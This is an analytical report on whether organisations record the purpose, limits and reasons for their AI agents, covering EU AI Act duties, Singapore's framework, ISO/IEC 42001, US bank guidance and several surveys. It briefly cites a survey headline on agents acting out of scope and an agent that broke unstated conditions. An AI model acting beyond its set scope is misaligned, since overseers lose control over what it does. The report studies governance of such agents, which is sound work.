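Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. For most high-risk systems, the provider does the assessment itself, according to a guide from the vendor Standard Intelligence. The guide also says that a ten-year period for keeping the documentation starts when the system first goes on the EU market. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the Act has simpler documentation duties for smaller companies.

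A file kept for ten years can remain after most of its authors have left, but it can also go out of date. The main trigger for a fresh assessment is a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't foresee in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Giving an agent a new job would count, but a 12% rise in prices probably wouldn't, because it changes neither the software nor its stated use.

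Providers of high-risk systems must also have a plan for monitoring them after sale. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) explains that the Commission no longer has to impose a standard template for this plan and will instead publish guidance by September 2027. A provider could include outside conditions such as prices in its plan if someone thought to add them.

### Where the Act asks for reasons

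The Act does require reasons for some decisions. The clearest example is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. A bank may exceptionally process data on ethnicity to check whether its lending system disadvantages an ethnic group. Its records must then explain why this was strictly necessary and why other data wouldn't have been enough. This explanation closely resembles an architectural decision record because it includes the option the bank rejected.

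The other example is the exemption from the high-risk duties for systems that are used in a high-risk field but pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must document its assessment before the system goes into use, and national authorities can ask to see it. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, but the July amendments removed two items from the entry, including the short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but a rejected job applicant, for example, can no longer look up the summary.

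### The dates, and the agents outside the high-risk duties

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)
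- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

High-risk systems already in use on those dates are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore start using a recruitment agent in 2027 and run it for years without these duties, even if its hiring criteria became badly out of date. The exemption may not last long for agents, because companies often replace the underlying language model. The amending regulation doesn't specify whether a new model counts as a significant change.

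Most of the agents described so far would probably fall outside the high-risk duties. Paying refunds, resetting passwords, writing code and emailing a digest of public tenders are not on the list of high-risk fields above. Software that only follows rules written by people isn't an AI system under the Act, according to the law firm Matheson (2026). The boundary is still uncertain because the Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were only drafts in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

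These duties are the same whether or not the AI system is an agent. The amended Act does mention "Agentic AI", but in a list of codes that shows which technologies an outside assessor is qualified to examine.

A company whose agents fall outside the high-risk duties still has some obligations. For example, providers and deployers must take measures to improve their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account the context in which they will use it. But the duties to document and monitor high-risk systems wouldn't apply to the refund agent, so the shop wouldn't breach them if its manager left without explaining the $100 limit.

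### A general assistant that starts screening applicants

Suppose a logistics firm in Rotterdam rents a general AI office assistant. The vendor's instructions describe drafting, summarising and searching documents. In January 2028, the head of HR connects it to the mailbox for job applications and has it score every CV out of 100. Recruiters read only those that score 70 or more.

Employment is one of the Act's high-risk fields, and a system that decides whose CV a person reads is unlikely to qualify for the exemption. The firm made the assistant high-risk by giving it a new purpose that the vendor didn't intend, so the firm becomes the screening system's provider as well as its deployer and takes on a provider's duties.

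| Record | Who must change it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's instructions and sales material | The vendor | Nothing, unless it begins offering the assistant for hiring |
| Intended purpose | The firm, as provider | It now covers screening, for stated jobs and under stated conditions |
| Technical documentation and conformity assessment | The firm, as provider | Both must cover the screening system |
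| Monitoring plan | The firm, as provider | It sets out how the firm will check the system in use |
| Entry in the EU database | The firm, as provider | The firm must register the screening system whether or not it claims the exemption |
| Exemption assessment | The firm, as provider | Needed only if the firm claims the system isn't high-risk |
| Staff training | The firm, as provider and deployer | Recruiters learn what the scores can and can't tell them |

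The firm should also update the assistant's system prompt, its permissions and its description in the company directory. Otherwise the directory would still list the assistant as an office assistant, while the firm's legal file would describe it as a recruitment tool.

The firm may find the technical documentation very hard to write because it didn't build the assistant. It shouldn't count on the vendor's files, because the obligation Steptoe describes doesn't apply if the original provider expressly specified that nobody may change the system into a high-risk one. A careful vendor will put that restriction in its terms, and the firm should look for it before connecting the mailbox.

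The vendor's position is less secure than the table suggests. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) notes that "intended purpose" comes from product safety law and fits awkwardly with assistants like ChatGPT and Copilot, which have no single purpose. Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance argues in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that failing to prevent a use is different from designing a system for it. She adds that this defence would fail if the vendor's documentation referred directly to high-risk uses. A list of "ideas for HR teams" in the help pages could therefore shift much of the responsibility back to the vendor.

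The change may also go unnoticed. The head of HR in this example made a deliberate decision, but in another company a recruiter might paste 40 CVs into the assistant one afternoon and ask for the best five. The Act's category of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers uses that depart from the intended purpose but result from predictable human behaviour (Future of Life Institute, *Article 3*). If the recruiter makes a habit of this, it's hard to say when it stops being misuse and becomes a new purpose that the company has adopted. If the assistant could already read the files, its permissions wouldn't change, so the identity system wouldn't flag the new use.

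A company can reduce this risk by making someone responsible for each use as well as each agent. At PwC Singapore, one of the companies in IMDA's guide, an internal report-writing tool has a "use case owner" who confirms that it serves a legitimate business need and suits its intended purpose. An owner like that at the Rotterdam firm would at least have a reason to ask why the assistant was reading CVs.

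IMDA also describes two companies with agents built for recruitment, and their records suggest what the firm would need to add. Workday gives users factsheets that list what its agents can do, such as comparing candidates with job requirements, and what they can't, such as making hiring decisions. X0PA trains users to recognise cases its agents handle badly, including unusual career paths and candidates with little recorded history. There would be no reason to include either kind of information in a general assistant's instructions. Without it, the Rotterdam recruiters might never learn that the people scoring below 70 include everyone who changed profession at 40.

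### Singapore's framework

IMDA's framework is the most directly relevant of the alternatives because it was written for agents, but it is guidance. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, presented it as guidance at the launch in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version, 1.5, dates from May 2026 and was updated in June.

It asks organisations to define permitted uses and to record clearly any authority that a person delegates to an agent. It doesn't directly ask for the reason behind each limit, but the risk assessment should provide some of those reasons. Dayos, the company with the IT ticket agent, scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Those scores determined how much the agent may do alone. If Dayos keeps them, a new manager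 can find out why the agent may reset passwords but not alter security settings, and can revise the limit when one of the scores changes.

The framework also suggests matching the depth of a review to the size of the change. A small edit to a prompt could get a light review, while a new model or more autonomy could need a full one. This is sensible, but an organisation would need to classify changes by their effect instead of their length, since changing "$100" to "$1,000" is a small edit to a prompt. As in the earlier list of triggers, a departure doesn't prompt a review.

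### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. It is voluntary, but a company can have an outside body certify that it complies, and customers can require certification by contract. The standard covers AI systems generally, so it applies to agents.

The standard requires an organisation to list the controls it uses and justify each one it includes or leaves out. The shop might justify having an approval limit for refunds by saying that refunds attract fraud. This would help a successor, but it wouldn't explain why the limit is $100 instead of $200. The organisation must also repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. The standard lets the organisation decide whether the departure of a key employee is a significant change.

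### US bank guidance

American banks have had guidance since 2011 on "model risk", the risk of losses from relying on quantitative models, such as those that estimate whether borrowers will repay. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced that guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. According to a footnote in the new version, generative and agentic AI are "not within the scope of this guidance" because they are new and changing quickly.

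This is a pity, because some of it would suit agents well. The guidance says that developing a model generally begins with a clear statement of purpose. When a bank extends a model to a new use, it should consider further analysis of that use and review the existing controls, which is exactly what the Rotterdam firm needs to do. Validation includes documenting the main design choices, assumptions and judgements, so it comes closer to asking for reasons than a statement of use does. And monitoring should take account of changes in products, clients and market conditions. Of all the triggers in these four instruments, this is the one most likely to catch the shop's price rise. (The $100 limit itself would be outside the guidance even without the footnote, because simple rules don't count as models.)

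The Federal Reserve addresses staff turnover only indirectly. It says documentation can help a bank's operations continue without interruption, but nothing requires a review when a model's developer leaves. The stricter 2011 version called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works, its limitations and its key assumptions. This is almost the same test as giving a newcomer the file and asking them why the limit is $100.

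The new guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. Banks have to work out suitable controls for agents from their general risk management. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objects that this leaves bankers to answer the hardest questions themselves. More guidance may follow, since KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the regulators planned to request information on AI models, including agentic ones.

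| Instrument | Status | Covers agents? | Requires reasons for limits? | Does a departure trigger a review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Yes, with most duties on high-risk uses | Not in the definition of purpose; required for some other decisions | No |
| Singapore's framework | Guidance | Yes, written for them | Not directly; the risk assessment may contain them | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary standard | Yes | For having a control, not for its exact setting | Only if the organisation decides so |
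| US bank guidance | Guidance | No | It asks for design choices and assumptions | No |

### Do these duties keep records alive?

The best argument for a legal duty is that someone outside the company may read the file. Under the amended AI Act, bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through the market regulator, which can request it from the provider or the deployer. If a rejected applicant complained about the Rotterdam firm, somebody might well compare its file with what the assistant does. When the shop manager decided whether to write her note, she had no reason to expect that anyone would check it this way.

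Written reasons also get used when people have cause to look for them. EU laws begin with numbered explanations called recitals, which lawyers and judges consult when a rule is unclear. Anyone who wonders in 2035 why the high-risk duties started in December 2027 can read recital 40 of the amending regulation, even if everyone who negotiated the date has retired. The reasons for a refund limit may get less use, because a law has thousands of readers with money at stake and a refund limit may have only one.

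The argument against a legal documentation duty is that a company can satisfy it without anyone learning anything. Cyber Sierra's agent, which fills in security questionnaires from a client's policy files, shows how easily this could happen. According to IMDA, these questionnaires usually contain hundreds of repetitive questions, and the agent cut the work at a large financial institution from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Much of that work was probably drudgery, but someone who approves the agent's answers in 15 minutes will probably miss contradictions between policy files that they might have noticed by doing the work themselves.

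Lawmakers have also had doubts about the paperwork, and the European Union justified its amendments partly by saying that the compliance burden was heavier than expected. That doesn't show that the files are useless. The high-risk duties haven't started yet, so there can be no evidence of how companies behave under them.

Nobody seems to have measured how often staff consult files like these, even in banks, which have had 15 years of guidance on them. A bank could easily check how many of its model files staff had opened in the past year for reasons other than preparing for an audit. It could then ask people who had recently taken over a model to explain its main limits, and see whether those who had read the file did better.

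A record is more likely to stay in use if the agent can't run without it. Ant International, a payments company, is trialling a system in which staff describe an agent's steps and constraints in a plain-language document, and software turns the document into the agent's code. Compliance officers can read and edit the document, and changing the agent means changing it. IMDA's description of the document mentions steps and constraints but not reasons, so the shop's version could still contain "$100" without an explanation.

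## How many organisations keep an intent record, and why many do not

It is hard to say how many organisations besides Ant International have written down what they want from their agents.

Most deployments almost certainly have some intent record, because agents normally run with a system prompt, and even one sentence there about the agent's job counts as a record. It is plausible that most lack a record that gives reasons and has an owner and a review date, but the surveys that seem to support this claim measured other things.

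### What the main surveys measured

Two surveys seem to provide good evidence that few organisations keep an intent record. In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026*, about 30% of organisations were reasonably mature at governing agents, and in Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), 21% said they had a mature model for it. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), however, 59% reported clear documentation of their agents' purpose. The table also includes an older survey by the research firm Gartner (2025) and a newer, US-only survey by Deloitte.

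| Survey | Respondents | Dates | Who paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | About 500 organisations | December 2025 to January 2026 | McKinsey | About 30% at level three or higher |
| Deloitte, global | 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries | August to September 2025 | Deloitte | 21% have a mature model for governing agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 418 IT and security professionals | January 2026 | Token Security, a vendor | 59% clearly document agents' purpose |
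| Gartner | 360 IT application leaders | May to June 2025 | Gartner | 13% strongly agree that they have the right governance for agents |
| Deloitte, US | 501 leaders at organisations that at least pilot agents | April to June 2026 | Deloitte | Fewer than half have defined how people and agents work together |

McKinsey's 30% figure covers more than whether organisations record their intent. McKinsey rates organisations on four levels, from developing basic practices to having a comprehensive and proactive programme. About 30% reached level three in strategy, in governance generally, and in the governance and control of agents. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, which covers an earlier edition, describes a model with 21 subdimensions under four headings, so each score probably combines many practices. A company could miss level three because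 it monitors its agents badly, even if it has recorded a good reason for every limit it sets on them.

Joseph Ours of Centric Consulting cites the same 30% to argue that companies neglect to get permission from the outside platforms their agents use. The figure doesn't identify a lack of permission or a lack of intent records, so it doesn't specifically support an argument about either.

Deloitte's 21% has a different problem. Deloitte prints the survey question beneath each of its charts, but the 21% has no chart and no question, so a reader can't tell what "mature" meant to the people who answered. Many of them also had few agents to govern, since only 23% of the companies used agents even moderately. If all the companies with mature governance were among those users, then

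$$\frac{21}{23} \approx 91\%$$

of the moderate or heavier users would have it. If none were, the share would be zero. Neither extreme is likely, but Deloitte doesn't publish the breakdown that would narrow the range.

### The figure on written purpose

The alliance's 59% is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring an intent record, and it suggests that most organisations have at least part of one. Token Security financed the survey and helped to write the questions (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), but it had little reason to inflate this figure. It sells software that restricts agents to their purpose, so a low figure would have helped its sales more. *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026), Token's own post about the results, mentions that 52% have a defined process for creating agents but leaves out the 59%.

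In the same survey, 66% reported clear guardrails that define what agents may do, and 68% reported reviewing permissions. It would be useful to know how many do all three, but the published percentages hardly constrain the answer:

$$\max(0,\; 0.59 + 0.66 + 0.68 - 2) = 0 \;\le\; P(\text{all three}) \;\le\; 0.59.$$

The true share is probably nearer the top of this range, because companies that are careful about one of these things tend to be careful about the others. Even so, reviewers checking permissions might confirm that the refund agent still needs the payment system without asking whether $100 is still the right limit. The alliance's summary does not cover reasons or how companies rank competing goals.

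The respondents may also have been too optimistic. Although 68% were highly confident that they could see all their agents, 82% had discovered an unknown one in the past year, so at least half of the respondents were in both groups. IT and security staff can't confirm that their company has documented the purpose of an agent they haven't found.

The published results of these five surveys don't show how many organisations have written down an agent's purpose, limits and reasons, given that record an owner and reviewed it, so the claim that most haven't is an inference. The best evidence about reasons covers only coding agents in open-source projects, where Zarzycki found that 74% of the directives given to agents had no reason attached. Those projects are public and run by programmers, so agents at a hospital or an insurer could be much better documented, or worse.

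### How a finding changes when people repeat it

The alliance reported that 79% of respondents consider "context-aware controls" important for the next two years. Simko's post repeated the figure but described the controls as "context-aware, intent-based controls". Context could mean the time of day or the sensitivity of a file, so the original figure is weak evidence of demand for intent records.

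Descriptions of a finding from Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, differ in a similar way. EMA surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for the security vendor Cequence. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that 47% lacked a reliable inventory of their agents. TechInformed describes the same 47% as lacking an "automated, centralized inventory". A company that tracks its agents in a careful spreadsheet might have a reliable inventory, but it would not have an automated one.

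A better study would count agents instead of companies, because the claim is about deployments and these surveys give a bank with 2,000 agents the same weight as a shop with one. Researchers could pick 400 agents at random from the inventories of many companies, ask to see what each company has written about them, and check whether it includes a purpose, limits and reasons, an owner, and a last review date. That would give an estimate to within about five percentage points for the agents in the inventories. It would miss agents missing from the inventories, which are probably the worst documented.

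### Have leaders settled what they want?

If the narrower claim is true, one reason may be that companies have no agreed intent to write down. Proctor, in *Why AI Agents Drift from Business Intent as Adoption Grows*, argues that a company's intent consists mainly of its rules for trade-offs, such as whether service or cost comes first. Employees pick these rules up from meetings and corrections, so few companies have had to state them. To test this, he suggests asking five senior leaders for the company's rule on one such trade-off, and he predicts five confident and different answers.

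Proctor describes a hotel group with three agents. One raised room rates and restricted discounts when demand was high. Another offered loyal guests discounts for the same dates, and the booking system rejected some of them. The third compensated top-tier guests generously for poor service, while the first held those guests to strict cancellation terms. Each agent met its own department's goals, but nobody had decided how much short-term revenue the group would give up to keep a loyal guest. The leaders eventually agreed on an order of priority, and the agents then needed little rework.

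This is a clear account of how the problem could arise, but it's a consultant's opinion. Proctor doesn't name the hotel group or give data, and his firm, Inteq, sells help with writing such rules.

Gartner has some indirect evidence from a survey in which only 14% of respondents strongly agreed that IT, business users and leadership were aligned on which problems AI will solve. Leaders who agree on the problems could still disagree on trade-offs. For example, they could all want an agent to handle refunds but disagree about how much fraud to accept. The 14% figure also makes alignment look lower because it counts only strong agreement. On another question in the same survey, whether agents will replace applications, 12% strongly agreed and 34% somewhat agreed.

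Disagreement could also make people reluctant to write anything down. Suppose the refund shop's head of sales wants fast refunds and its finance director wants less fraud. Both could approve an agent with a vague goal such as "settle genuine claims quickly". They would argue if they read the manager's sentence about making honest customers wait, so she might prefer to set the limit without explaining it.

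### Is it anybody's job?

Several departments have a stake in setting an agent's limits. Security controls its access, legal interprets the rules, IT runs it, and a business unit wants the work done. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that an alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals found fragmented responsibility for agents' access and authentication. The finding doesn't show whether responsibility for an agent's purpose is also split.

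McKinsey found that organisations with clear ownership of responsible AI had an average maturity score of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those without a clearly accountable function. An owner may well help, but spending may also explain some of the gap, because companies that invest at least $25 million in responsible AI score higher and can more easily afford an owner. The comparison may also be partly circular, if having an owner itself raises the governance score.

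No survey shows that reasons go unrecorded because responsibility is split. That explanation is plausible in the shop, where an engineer would expect the manager to document the limit and she might expect the engineer to do it. Even with a single owner, the incentives to record reasons are weak, as they are in software teams.

### Do vendors sell the wrong thing?

A vendor can demonstrate enforcement in two minutes by having an agent attempt a $140 refund, which the software then holds. The vendor can't demonstrate the benefit of recording the reason for a limit, because that benefit might come two years later, when somebody uses the reason to choose a better limit. Buyers may therefore see many products that block actions and few that record purposes.

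There is decent evidence about what vendors emphasise. Okta sells identity software, and its *AI Agents at Work 2026* lists three questions that organisations must be able to answer: where their agents are, what they can connect to and what they can do. The list doesn't include why an agent exists. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), which compares 23 governance products using public documents, notes that a product can reliably block a tool call while holding little information about the business obligation behind it.

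Some vendors, such as Token, advertise software that infers an agent's intent from its identity, logs and other activity data. This could help a company that has just discovered an unknown agent, but it mostly shows what the agent does. In the shop, the software might infer that the agent pays refunds up to $100 and passes larger ones to a clerk. If that limit is out of date, the inferred purpose would be too.

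The evidence that vendors have crowded out written statements of purpose is much weaker. If they had, many companies should be enforcing limits on agents and few should be documenting their purpose. In the alliance's survey, 59% said they document purpose, while 11% automatically block an agent that exceeds its scope and another 38% require a person's approval. In EMA's survey, only 34% checked an agent's authority at the moment it acts. On these self-reported figures, companies are at least as likely to write down a purpose as to enforce a limit.

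### Are agents arriving too quickly?

Companies are adopting agents quickly. In Deloitte's global survey, 23% of companies used agents at least moderately, and 74% expected to within two years. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) published another survey with the identity vendor Strata and concluded that agents are spreading faster than identity and security frameworks can adapt. Strata says 23% of organisations have a formal company-wide strategy for agent identity, while 37% rely on informal practices.

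Budget pressure leads companies to rush. An AI architect at a healthcare company told Deloitte that redesigning processes was too expensive because the company needed to show a return within three to six months, so it adds agents to its existing processes. A team on that schedule may copy a limit from the old process without asking where it came from.

Policies therefore probably lag behind agents, but nobody has measured the lag. A company could measure it by listing its agents beside the policies that govern them and comparing the dates. An old policy isn't necessarily wrong. A rule against sharing customers' medical records, for example, may need no revision when an agent starts following it.

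If speed were the whole explanation, companies should catch up as they gain experience. Deloitte's US survey gives this a little support: 16% of all respondents said their business processes were prepared for agents, compared with 46% of those already using agents at scale. But the group using agents at scale was only 15% of the sample, or about 75 respondents, and companies with well-documented processes may find it easier to expand their use of agents.

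### Nobody had written down the old process either

Poorly documented processes and a lack of training may also explain why many organisations keep no intent record, and this explanation has at least as much support as the previous one. The leaders Deloitte interviewed for its US survey blamed their lack of preparation partly on processes that were poorly documented and poorly understood. An agent that takes over such a process has to work from the same incomplete documentation. In McKinsey's survey, nearly 60% of respondents cited knowledge and training gaps as a barrier to responsible AI, which made it the most common answer. Neither finding is specifically about intent records, but both come from people describing their own organisations rather than from a consultant describing clients.

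This also makes the missing reasons less surprising. A shop that never recorded why a clerk needed approval for refunds above $100 is unlikely to start recording such reasons when an agent takes over from the clerk.

### The case against a separate layer

Many organisations may already have most of the rules they need. Christopher Steffen, who wrote EMA's report, says that most organisations have policies and are confident in them, and that "the gap is between what's written down and what's enforced". Frontier also says that a shortage of governance language is no longer the main problem. If they are right, a company with a limited budget should spend it on enforcing its existing rules.

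A risk register is a good example of an existing record. It lists things that could go wrong, usually with a response, a responsible person and a review date for each. The shop's register might list false refund claims, with a clerk checking claims above $100 and the head of customer service reviewing the entry every spring. That entry is already an intent record, and a better one than most system prompts. A second document for the agent would also need maintaining, and the two could end up with different limits.

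Deloitte also recommends building AI governance into existing risk and oversight structures instead of creating parallel "shadow" functions. Frontier warns that a governance platform can destroy value by making every legitimate action slow or expensive, and an intent layer with its own committee could easily do that.

A new record could also give false assurance. In EMA's survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave new agents just the access their task required. If companies had to fill in a "purpose" field for every agent, most would soon report that they had done so, whether or not the entries were useful.

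The argument is weaker where nobody has connected the existing records to the agents. One AI leader told Deloitte's researchers that their company had no clear inventory of its active AI tools, so it couldn't have known which policies applied to them. The head of AI strategy at a large European bank said that language models upended the governance many organisations had prepared for traditional models. Intent that managers keep only in their heads doesn't help the agent either. Voroshilov's agent usually broke the conditions that its prompt left out, although any experienced employee would probably have known them.

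### Which deployments need more than they have?

Existing records are most likely to be enough when an agent does one job for one department and a person can easily judge its output. Dayos's IT ticket agent is close to this, and its limits come from a risk assessment that the company already needed. Existing records are probably also enough for an agent that drafts compliance memos for a lawyer, because the law and the firm's policies supply most of the reasons and the lawyer reads every memo. In these cases, the agent's entry in the company directory should only need to identify the relevant policy.

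An explicit record is more valuable when an agent acts without approval and its limits, such as the $100 limit, reflect somebody's judgement. Even then, a few sentences in the risk register would do instead of a separate layer, provided that the rule's own file includes a note directing the next engineer there.

The case for a separate intent record is strongest in companies like Proctor's hotel group, where agents from several departments deal with the same customers. Neither the revenue department's policy nor the loyalty department's can settle how the two departments' goals rank against each other. Someone with authority over both has to decide, and the decision has to be recorded where both teams will consult it before they change their agents. Although the word "layer" suggests something much larger, one page of priorities with an owner could be enough for most companies.
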